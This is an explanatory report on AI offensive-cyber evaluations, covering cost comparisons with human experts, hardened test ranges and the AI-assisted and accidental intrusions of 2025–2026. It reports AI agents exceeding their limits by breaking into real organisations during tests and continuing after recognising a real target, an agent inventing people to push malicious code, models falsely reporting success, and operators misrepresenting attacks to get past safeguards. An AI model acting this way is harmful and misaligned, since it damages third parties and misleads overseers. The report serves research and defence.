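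AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. The test range, The Last Ones, has no defenders, so the results do not show how an agent copes with them. The results also do not show how stealthy an agent can be, because there is no penalty for triggering alarms.

AISI was equally cautious in its May post on the speed of progress, which says the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well the measured abilities would carry over to real defended networks.

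The completions led AISI to change its tests. In April it argued that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the strongest models from one another, and it planned ranges with monitoring and a live response to intrusions. Zero Energy was part of this move to harder tests.

### Whether a human expert would be cheaper

One objection to treating these results as evidence of danger is that an attacker could hire a person instead. AISI estimates that an expert would take about 20 hours. The expert might succeed every time, while the first Mythos Preview failed in seven out of ten attempts. Whether the objection holds depends on how much each attempt costs and how many attempts an attacker can make.

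Cost per success is the measure to use. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, but newer models can cost more. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168 and used a median of 73.1 million tokens, or about $230 per 100 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $429 per solved run.

The table combines these three prices with completion rates that AISI and CAISI measured on The Last Ones. The prices and the rates come from different models, so the results are scenarios, not measurements of any one model. The figure in brackets is the hourly fee at which an expert who always finishes in 20 hours would cost the same.

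| Completion rate | $85 per attempt | $230 per attempt | $429 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $850 ($43 an hour) | $2,300 ($115 an hour) | $4,290 ($215 an hour) |
| 3 in 10 | $283 ($14 an hour) | $767 ($38 an hour) | $1,430 ($72 an hour) |
| 6 in 10 | $142 ($7 an hour) | $383 ($19 an hour) | $715 ($36 an hour) |

If the expert charges $100 an hour, or $2,000 for the whole attack, the model is cheaper in every case except the two in which it costs at least $230 per attempt and succeeds only once in ten. This calculation leaves out the cost of setting up the scaffold, getting access to the network and checking the result. But at $230 per attempt and 3 completions in 10, an attacker could pay for 12 hours of an expert's help with each completed attack and still spend less than $2,000.

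DeepSeek V4-Pro completed none of its ten attempts, which cost an estimated $1.19 each. An attacker could buy more than 1,600 attempts for the price of the expert, but they would all fail if the model lacks a skill that one of the later steps requires.

The objection is stronger on reliability. With a model that succeeds 3 times in 10, an attacker would need nine independent attempts for a 95% chance of getting into one particular network. At $230 each, these would cost $2,070, about the same as the expert. In a real network, a failed attempt may also alert the victim and prevent a second. A good human expert could therefore still be the better choice for a single valuable target, although AISI estimated only how long the work takes (20 hours), not how often experts would succeed.

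Reliability matters much less to an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into. At $230 per attempt, trying each of 100 networks like The Last Ones once would cost $23,000, and a model with a 30% completion rate would break into about 30 of them. An expert who never failed would take 600 hours to break into 30 such networks and would cost $60,000. The attacker could also run many copies of the model at once, while finding several skilled people willing to commit a crime is difficult and risky.

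This comparison assumes that the attacker has access to 100 weakly defended networks and a model that won't refuse the task. Kimi K3 meets the second condition more easily than the closed models do, but its completion rate was only 1 in 10. At that rate, it would be cheaper than the $2,000 expert if an attempt cost less than $200. AISI estimated that an attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2, another large downloadable model.

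## Tests on hardened and defended networks

An attacker who can choose among 100 weak networks does not need to break into a strong one. A company can avoid being one of the weak ones by hardening its network before an attack. Harrow Optics would do this by patching its web server and removing the passwords from its files. It could also add active defence, which works during an attack. For example, an employee might notice that someone used the website's password to open the file server at three in the morning, and disable the account.

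On a hardened network without defenders, an agent can keep looking for a way through until its budget runs out, whereas an active defender can end the search early. An agent could therefore cope well with hardening and badly with defenders, so its result against one is weak evidence of how it would do against the other.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

After models began to complete The Last Ones, a weakly defended range, AISI built Zero Energy to test whether a model could breach a well-protected company network. AISI worked on the range with SpecterOps for five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design.

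The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three Active Directory forests: corporate, management, and research and development. A forest is a separate collection of accounts, machines and permissions with its own administrators. Unlike at Harrow Optics, where controlling one directory server gives access to every account, controlling the corporate forest would not automatically give an agent any rights in the research forest.

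Help Net Security lists further controls. Employees use single sign-on, where one system checks their logins to many services. Administrators do their privileged work on a dedicated workstation, so their credentials stay off ordinary machines. The machines sign internal traffic to expose tampering, or encrypt it to keep intruders from reading it. Endpoint protection, software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity, runs automatically.

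The agent began on its own attacking machine, connected to the network but without an account. AISI gave it no hints and one objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. It had to prove this by submitting the built-in administrator account's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* describes this hash as a reusable credential, so an attacker who has it may not need the password itself.

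AISI did not plant a route to that account. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would complete the range.

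### Results on Zero Energy

AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had done so. It had tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The five-hour figure in headlines such as Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took nearly three times as long. Even so, the median cost of a successful run was 61% lower than for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two and a half months earlier.

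GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is good evidence that it can beat this network reliably. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about other hardened networks, because every run was against the same one. If Zero Energy has a weakness that the Astra models happen to be good at exploiting, all 23 successes may depend on it.

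Tests on individual products suggest that good security still often stops these models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones on FrontierCyber, the benchmark of real software and hardware. These rates are compatible with a perfect score on Zero Energy, because a network offers an attacker more than one target. If an agent could break into 30% of products, and a network exposed ten products with independent weaknesses, the agent would have a 97% chance of breaking into at least one, though it would still have to get from there to its objective.

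The Astra results show that a route exists, so GPT-5.6 Sol failed because of its own limits or those of its scaffold and budget.

### What AISI means by original research

On a range with planted weaknesses, an agent can make a lot of progress by recognising a known flaw and applying a method it learned in training. AISI describes the Astra models' work on Zero Energy as closer to research. The models formed and tested hypotheses, combined what they had learned from different systems, and drew on protocol analysis (the study of how machines exchange messages), the inner workings of operating systems, and cryptography.

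Suppose the directory server at Harrow Optics rejects everything the agent tries. An agent that knows only a list of methods stops when the list runs out, but one that does research might suspect that two servers handle the same unusual request differently. It could test this by sending requests to both and comparing the replies. A difference could point to a weakness that no manual describes. If the replies match, the agent can rule out that idea and form another.

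AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges, but those contained planted routes, which gave agents less reason to experiment. The new range may therefore explain some of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol is the fairer comparison because it faced the same network, and it never finished. AISI thought the findings supported OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at its Critical level, although expert attackers may already know some of the methods.

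### How far the caveats could change the result

The most serious caveat about the hardening is the router error, which let the agents skip taking over an outer machine. They still had no login details, but Mathur quotes AISI's description of their starting point as "a position of assumed compromise". The runs did not test the barriers between sections of the network, an important part of hardening, as AISI had planned.

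If the missing stage had stopped GPT-6.2 Astra in half of its runs, the model would still have succeeded in about six of 12. At $168 per run, including failures, each success would have cost $336. The model would have failed every run only if it could never get past that stage. The error did not make the range easy either, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access. Real companies also misconfigure routers, and AISI's own review missed this mistake.

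AISI also switched off virtualisation-based security, a group of Windows protections, because it did not work well on simulated machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets so that an intruder who controls a machine cannot simply read them. Switching it off would have helped the agents a great deal if they collected credentials from one machine after another, but very little if they reached the administrator account another way.

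The patches dated from before September, so they were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A hardened target, as usually defined, has current patches. But the agents had no internet access, so they could exploit the flaws that newer patches had fixed only if they knew about them from training or discovered them independently. A real attacker with internet access could look these flaws up, and so would gain more from an out-of-date network.

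The range was small and had no cloud services, real users or old systems. AISI acknowledges that a company network entirely on its own premises is unusual today. These differences limit how widely the result applies, but they could make a real network either harder or easier to attack than the range. A cloud provider may run the login system better than the company could, and its security tools may catch an intruder, but unmaintained old machines and employees who reuse passwords would give an agent more ways in.

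The absence of a security team could change the outcome far more. Suppose a team has a 5% chance in any hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run takes 15.4 hours, would then have a 45% chance of staying in the network that long. GPT-6 Astra, whose median is 42.6 hours, would have only an 11% chance. If the team's chance were 20% an hour, GPT-6.2 Astra's would fall to about 3%. These figures exaggerate the risk to the agent if it does much of its work on its own machine, where the victim's staff cannot see it. They also assume that the agent doesn't slow down or change its methods to avoid notice.

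The narrow objective leaves out the last stage of an attack. An agent that controls the research network's administrator account can probably reach most of the research, but it hasn't copied anything out, damaged any equipment or kept its access while people tried to remove it. Copying the data may be easier than gaining that control, but large transfers can attract attention, so leaving out this stage matters more on a monitored network.

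AISI tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The results are still evidence of what the models can do, but safeguards affect who could use that ability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's refusals. But one answer is much less useful than help with a whole intrusion, and OpenAI says it applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI also requires separate verification for access to the public version's cyber functions.

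### Why AISI calls the result a floor

AISI describes its findings as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities. It expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. According to Engadget, AISI also said that, because of the models' novel behaviour, it believes their capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared".

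The first argument applies most clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score had room to rise. GPT-6.2 Astra had already succeeded in every run, so better conditions could only have made it faster or cheaper, and AISI would need a harder range to find its limit. The argument from novel behaviour is weaker. AISI had not anticipated how the models would work, so it has reason to expect more surprises, but the behaviour does not measure any further ability.

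An agent's success against real companies could be lower than this result suggests. The same model might do worse if the router were repaired, the missing protections were turned on and a security team were defending the network. An attacker who couldn't get around OpenAI's safeguards might make no progress at all.

AISI said the findings were evidence of substantial progress but asked readers to keep these limits in mind. CursDeGuvernare reports that cyber ability advanced faster in 2026 than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the models "blew through" the defences the first time AISI tested them.

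### How the NCSC read the result

Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks without human help.

This judgement depends on how ordinary companies' networks compare with the range. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. If a model can defeat Zero Energy, it can probably defeat some weaker configurations. This inference is sound for companies that have neither hardened their networks nor arranged for anyone to monitor them. Zero Energy is a poor guide for a company with weak configuration but a good security team. According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks such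 attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

He acknowledged that most of his advice was familiar: remove unnecessary internet connections, protect administrator accounts, keep tested backups and watch continuously for intruders. He also told organisations to patch flaws within hours instead of days and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Removing connections and protecting accounts are hardening measures, while monitoring is useful only as part of an active defence.

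A month earlier, the NCSC had said in its annual review that it expected AI mainly to speed up and scale existing attack techniques, according to techUK's summary, *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. The NCSC had seen AI used in real attacks, but never to enable a new class of attack. Zero Energy is a laboratory result, so it does not contradict that record, but it does show that models can work out their own approach to a network with no planted weakness.

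Haigh expects downloadable models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that downloadable models trail the leading ones by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would end between January and March 2027. The forecast may be too confident. When AISI estimated a similar lag in July, it warned that it was not predicting whether downloadable models would repeat the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models' jump came even later.

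### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the security company Alias Robotics, tested active defence directly. In 20 experiments, one AI agent attacked a network while another defended it. Half the experiments used a simulated company network and half a simulated military one. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, which had failed to complete The Last Ones in AISI's tests. The researchers instructed it to behave like one of five known hacking groups, four linked to Russia or China and one to North Korea.

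The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller security model made by Alias Robotics. It worked from a machine that collected security logs from across the network. It used a 30-minute head start to change passwords, tighten firewalls and review service settings. After the attacker arrived, the defender watched for signs of intrusion and could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services. Each experiment lasted about six hours in total.

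The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent gained control of the whole Windows domain or spread to at least three machines. They counted a defence as successful if the agent compromised no machines, or compromised only one and could not spread from it.

| Network | Experiments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 | Attacker succeeded in all 10, taking 2 to 12 machines |
| Military | 10 | Successful defence or stalemate in all 10 |

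The same side came out ahead whichever hacking group and defender were chosen. On the company network, the attacker usually needed only two or three hours. In 8 of the 10 experiments there, it took over the defender's software for managing the machines and used it to control them, which no group's profile had suggested. Defensive software can give an intruder a new route if the company doesn't harden it too.

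The military network itself, rather than active defence, may have stopped the attacker. In earlier experiments for *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an AI attacker with no opponent took about 48 hours in total to fully compromise a military network and about 4 hours to fully compromise a company network. Attackers in the new experiments had about five and a half hours, which was long enough for the company network but a small fraction of the time the military network had required.

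Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped the attackers, because they had run out of routes and kept repeating the same scans. Agents do get stuck this way, and full compromise is a much higher standard than taking three machines. But an attacker facing no defender had eventually found a way through a military network, so the defender's changes may have closed the routes, or the new attackers may have stopped looking for them. Running the same attacker on the same network for the same number of hours, without a defender, would help show which happened.

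That comparison would still not separate hardening from active defence, because the defender did both. A third version could let the defender make its changes in the first 30 minutes, then remove the defender before the attack. If the attacker still failed, hardening would be enough to explain the result. If the attacker succeeded, the defender's later responses would explain the earlier failure.

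The earlier experiments did include some comparison with undefended networks, in which adding an AI defender reduced attackers' success rates by 0 to 55%. Alias Robotics also makes the attacking framework and one of the defending models, and one of the researchers works for the company that supplied both ranges. It would therefore be valuable for independent researchers to repeat the tests, especially with a stronger attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 was already four months old when the results appeared, and the researchers did not test Claude Mythos Preview or either Astra model.

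### Evidence on detection and stealth

Wins and losses are a poor measure of stealth, because a defender may notice an intruder immediately but fail to remove it, or block one with a firewall without noticing the attempt. To measure stealth, an evaluator would record when the first alert appeared, whether the defender connected it with an attack, and how far the agent had got by then.

AISI has long wanted to test agents on defended networks. Ghanem described defensive tools as part of AISI's range designs in early 2025, but in July 2026 the ranges still had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection but not the live response that AISI had planned in April.

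The Astra models completed Zero Energy with that endpoint protection running, but they may still have triggered alerts. Endpoint protection can raise an alert without blocking the activity that caused it. On this range, no one was there to investigate alerts, and the number of alerts did not affect the score.

Other tests provide only limited evidence, such as the uncounted honeypot alarms in Liu and colleagues' logs. Evasion, or getting past detection, is one of the three subjects of Irregular's short challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of these 22 challenges at least once, but the total does not show how it did on evasion alone. Solving a challenge at least once is also a lenient standard for stealth, because an agent that sets off an alarm on its first attempt may not get another.

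Imitating another attacker is a different kind of concealment, and *Synthetic APTs* tested it more thoroughly. In the ten successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the agent's techniques appeared in the official ATT&CK profile of the group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake the agent for the real group. That might help an attacker avoid blame, but it would not hide the attack, and could make it easier to notice if the defender already watches for that group's methods.

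## Intrusions by AI agents in real networks

On a cyber range, the evaluator builds both the target and its defences. Real intrusions involve working companies, neglected systems and sometimes a security team, all of which ranges usually leave out. But real intrusions are not designed as tests, so it is often unclear how much the agent did alone or how often it failed. In some cases, a person chose the targets and used an agent to attack them. In others, an agent accidentally entered a real organisation's systems during an evaluation.

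### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. Most public information about the case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

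The operators supplied the targets and falsely presented the work to Claude as defensive testing. Claude then explored networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

People made the most important decisions. They approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and decided which data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

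If the group had attacked Harrow Optics, an operator would have reviewed the agent's plan before it broke into the web server, again before it used the website's password on the file server, and again before it copied the lens designs. An agent on a range gets no such review. The model might have managed without the operators if they approved everything, but they may have saved the operation if they rejected bad plans. Anthropic does not report how often they refused.

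Claude's false reports included credentials that didn't work and public information presented as an important discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The main criticism of Anthropic's account is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses that other defenders could look for in their logs. It also didn't show how it arrived at 80 to 90%. Part of its evidence was that the model made several requests per second at peak times, too many for a person to direct individually, but that doesn't show who did the planning. The group's own software tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase, so the model had the kind of help that Incalmo gave models on research ranges.

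### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Claims of autonomy became bolder in 2026, but the public evidence for them varies widely.

| Case | Made public | Basis for the claim of autonomy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database extortion, known as JADEPUFFER | July | Code left by the attacker, and the speed of its corrections | Fairly strong |
| Attacks on over 1,200 websites | October | A researcher watched the agents at work | Strong |
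| Agent caught in a decoy system | October | The agent's instructions | Weak, shows design only |
| Attacks on French websites | November | Software and stolen data on an exposed server | Moderate |
| European Commission | November | Officials' statements | Weak |
| Canadian government and a UK department | November | Officials' statements | Weak |

Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions*, which republishes a Reuters story, describes a campaign that began on 25 September. A Chinese-speaking hacker gave agents instructions of fewer than 100 characters and left them to work. The targets were mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could follow the attacks live because the hacker had left the agents' control platform exposed to the internet.

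HuffPost Greece's *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the same story, reports more than 100 breached companies, so the agents got into roughly 8% of the sites they tried. Fagerland estimated the cost of the AI models at $5,000, which is about $4 per site tried and $50 per breach. Successful attacks took an average of 23 hours. The successful attacks alone would have taken more than three months if done one at a time, but the campaign had lasted only about three weeks, so the agents must have worked on several sites at once.

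This supports the argument that a low success rate matters little to an attacker who doesn't care which company they breach. However, breaking into a website may be only the start of an attack chain. Reuters could not establish whether the hacker stole any data. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack affected only a separate site with product support information, and the machinery maker Deere found no evidence of access to sensitive information. In one of the most elaborate intrusions, the agents themselves reported that they had succeeded. Claude made false claims during GTG-1002, so investigators would need to check such reports against the victims' systems.

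JADEPUFFER went further along the attack chain. According to Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*, the security company Sysdig found that an agent had entered one server, stolen credentials, moved to a second server and encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records. It then deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. Every weakness it exploited was basic, such as an unpatched flaw or a factory-default password.

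Sysdig reconstructed the attack from code the agent wrote, which contained plain-English explanations of each step. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the problem, rewrote its code and logged in within 31 seconds. A person could hardly have done this so quickly, so a model almost certainly adapted the attack as it ran. The timing is weaker evidence that nobody chose the target or gave instructions between stages.

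Google's threat researchers also studied material that an attacker had left exposed. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes a server running several agents that looked for flaws in web software, wrote exploits and launched them automatically. GeekWeek's *AI atakuje i wykrada dane bez udziału ludzi* adds that the server held stolen data and that the operator probably spoke Russian.

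The two outlets differ on how much of the attack was automatic. Business Standard claims automation only for finding and exploiting flaws, and describes separate scripts that could support later stages. GeekWeek says everything up to and including the data theft ran without a person. The stolen data show that somebody completed attacks, but an operator could have started the later scripts by hand, so Business Standard's narrower claim fits the published evidence better.

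Symantec researchers set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attacker's agent tried to use it as a free source of computing power. The captured instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). The honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so Symantec could not observe how many of those actions the agent could carry out.

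Government statements are even harder to interpret. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and took several applications offline. A spokesperson called it "an AI generated cyber campaign" that used a publicly available tool, but declined to identify the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) cites a Politico report that the tool was ARTEX, which coordinates several AI agents. The EU's cybersecurity team, CERT-EU, warned about ARTEX on 5 November, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The Commission has not explained whether the tool ran the operation from start to finish or only scanned for weaknesses.

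On 30 November, Canada said it had detected unauthorised activity that appeared to involve AI tools, including a breach of an export permit system. The same day, the British prime minister said AI tools had enabled an attack that disrupted the welfare and pensions department. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports no details from either government about what the AI did. Canada said many of the methods were well known and AI helped attackers find and use weaknesses faster. The added speed would matter to defenders, but a person could have directed every stage.

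### Accidental intrusions during tests

Accidents during testing leave better evidence than most crimes because evaluators keep transcripts of their tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations for similar behaviour.

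Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. The models were solving capture-the-flag challenges in environments supplied by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the company had not intended to provide this access.

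Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim, a real company whose website address matched the name of the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public website that it took to be part of the exercise. Fifteen real systems ran the software, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

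These cases provide much stronger evidence of autonomy than government statements do, because Anthropic has the transcripts and nobody directed the models towards these victims. They are weaker evidence of skill, because Anthropic says the models used basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. But an organisation with weak passwords may also have weak monitoring, so this is little evidence of how an agent would fare against a capable security team. One defence did work, as the site where Mythos 5 published its software automatically removed it after about an hour.

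AISI had its own incident the same month, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran cyber ranges 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

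In an AISI test, an agent tried to deceive a real person without being told to, and failed. AISI found no resulting harm, but the attempt provides rare evidence about social engineering, which most ranges leave out. In some runs, AISI had set up the task incorrectly, and the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. That may have encouraged the behaviour, but agents also acted this way in runs where they had what they needed.

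The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days, from OpenAI and Anthropic, did not establish an industry pattern. More cases have since come to light. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. HuffPost Greece mentions an OpenAI agent that reached non-public files in the database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. "Unauthorised activity" may include failed attempts, so not all of the organisations were necessarily breached.

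### Why reported cases do not give a success rate

An evaluator who runs an agent ten times knows how many runs failed, but the number of attempts in real attacks is usually unknown. Suppose criminals send agents against 1,000 companies like Harrow Optics and break into 50, a success rate of 5%. Twenty of the victims notice, and two announce it. The public would also hear of two intrusions if the criminals had attacked only ten companies and broken into two, and both victims had announced it, but the success rate would then be 20%.

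The website campaign is unusual because Fagerland could count the attempts as well as the breaches. The number of GTG-1002's targets is also known, but Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, Anthropic might never have learned of the operation.

Dividing six by Anthropic's 141,006 runs shows how rarely these accidents happened under Anthropic's test conditions. The result is not a success rate, because most of the models never tried to enter a real system. An attacker would deliberately direct every run at a real target.

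Failed attacks are seldom reported, which makes agents look more capable than they are, while undetected intrusions make them look less capable. Two of the best-documented cases of 2026 were discovered because the attackers had left their own servers exposed, so attackers who take more care may be using methods that nobody has studied. AI companies and security firms also have a commercial interest in announcing firsts, and Anthropic, Sysdig and Google each claimed one, using different definitions of an autonomous attack.

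A single well-documented intrusion can still show that a type of attack is possible. JADEPUFFER is good evidence that an agent can carry an attack from one real server to another and cause damage. To find out how often an agent would succeed, or whether a better-defended company would have stopped the attack, evaluators need repeated attempts under known conditions, which they can arrange on a cyber range.

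### How the accidents changed testing

After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to tighten control of internet access, monitor tests as they ran, and reconsider how it designed tasks and their environments. On 1 October 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

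Anthropic had resumed external testing by 31 August. *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, by Mrinmay Dey of Reuters, reports that organisations testing Anthropic's models with reduced safeguards must now isolate the models, with no internet access by default. They must also check the isolation before a test and monitor the model throughout. The check matters because Anthropic had believed its earlier tests were offline.

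The main benefit of offline testing is that an agent's mistakes stay inside the range, but it can also make the results more reliable. During AISI's incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these, so their runs were no longer independent. Resetting the range between runs would not have removed the material, because it was stored on an outside website.

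An agent tested offline lacks resources a real attacker has, such as reports of recently discovered flaws. Its failures could therefore reflect missing information as well as a lack of skill, and success offline, as on Zero Energy, is more impressive. Offline testing also makes it harder to compare models over time, because a more capable new model may score lower than an older one that had internet access.

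Evaluators can reduce this drawback by copying documentation and tools onto a server inside the range. But they have to guess what an agent will need, and an agent that takes an unexpected approach may not have the right tool. AISI plans finer control over which connections its agents can make, to keep some of the realism. Choosing which websites to allow would not be enough, because GitHub, where programmers share code, hosts many tools that an agent might need but is also where the agent in AISI's test tried to get its malicious code accepted. An evaluator could let agents download from such a site but not post to it.

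## Models that link intrusion capability to catastrophic harm

An agent that takes over a simulated company harms nobody, and a real intrusion usually harms only one organisation. JADEPUFFER's victim lost whole databases, but that is far less than severe harm as OpenAI defines it (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). Researchers have built several models of what would have to happen for an intrusion to cause harm on that scale.

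### The chain from capability to harm

A capable agent leads to a catastrophe only if several other conditions hold. Someone who wants to cause harm must be able to use the agent, find suitable targets and avoid discovery for long enough. The intrusion must do real damage, and the victims must fail to recover before that damage grows.

| Link | What has to be true | What a range can show |
|---|---|---|
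| Capability | The agent can complete the attack | Direct evidence |
| Actor | Someone with a motive can get the model's help | Almost nothing |
| Targets | Enough weak organisations, or one important one, are within reach | How the agent does against one kind of network |
| Undetected operation | Defenders don't stop the attack in time | Direct evidence, but only with active defenders |
| Damaging effect | Control of machines causes physical or financial damage | Whether the agent reaches the machines, rarely what follows |
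| Failure to recover | Victims can't restore service quickly | Whether the agent can destroy backups, if the range has any |

An agent's score on a cyber range would be the same whether its attack delayed some orders or caused a catastrophe. If the agent encrypted every machine at Harrow Optics, customers would wait for their lenses while the company restored its backups. The same attack would be a catastrophe only if it hit a vast number of companies or if many lives depended on the machines.

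Some actors already have the capability and the access but hold back. Axios' *The Big One* (2026) reports that hackers linked to the Chinese government have broken into US critical infrastructure. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios that states know the United States would respond to an attack and might not limit its response to cyberspace. Partly for this reason, the experts Axios consulted tended to think accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

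Recovery from a cyberattack depends on institutions that no cyber range simulates. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises the US government's coordination and leadership during smaller incidents. If those problems persist, an intrusion could cause more damage in the US than the same intrusion would in a better-prepared country.

### Google DeepMind's attack-cost framework

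In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the expense of some attack stages has largely limited advanced attacks to well-funded groups, and that the main danger of AI is that it could drastically reduce those costs.

To decide which attacks to study, the team examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of past incidents. It chose seven types that were common, caused serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic), intercepting communications, two kinds of attack on web applications, and zero-day attacks. The team compares this selection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. An evaluator could track how AI changes the cost of each type of attack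 to see whether attacks in general are becoming cheaper.

The team then looked for bottlenecks, which it defines as stages that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Ten offensive security experts at Google studied 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Equifax breach. For each stage, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year.

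| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation (building exploits and malicious software) | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
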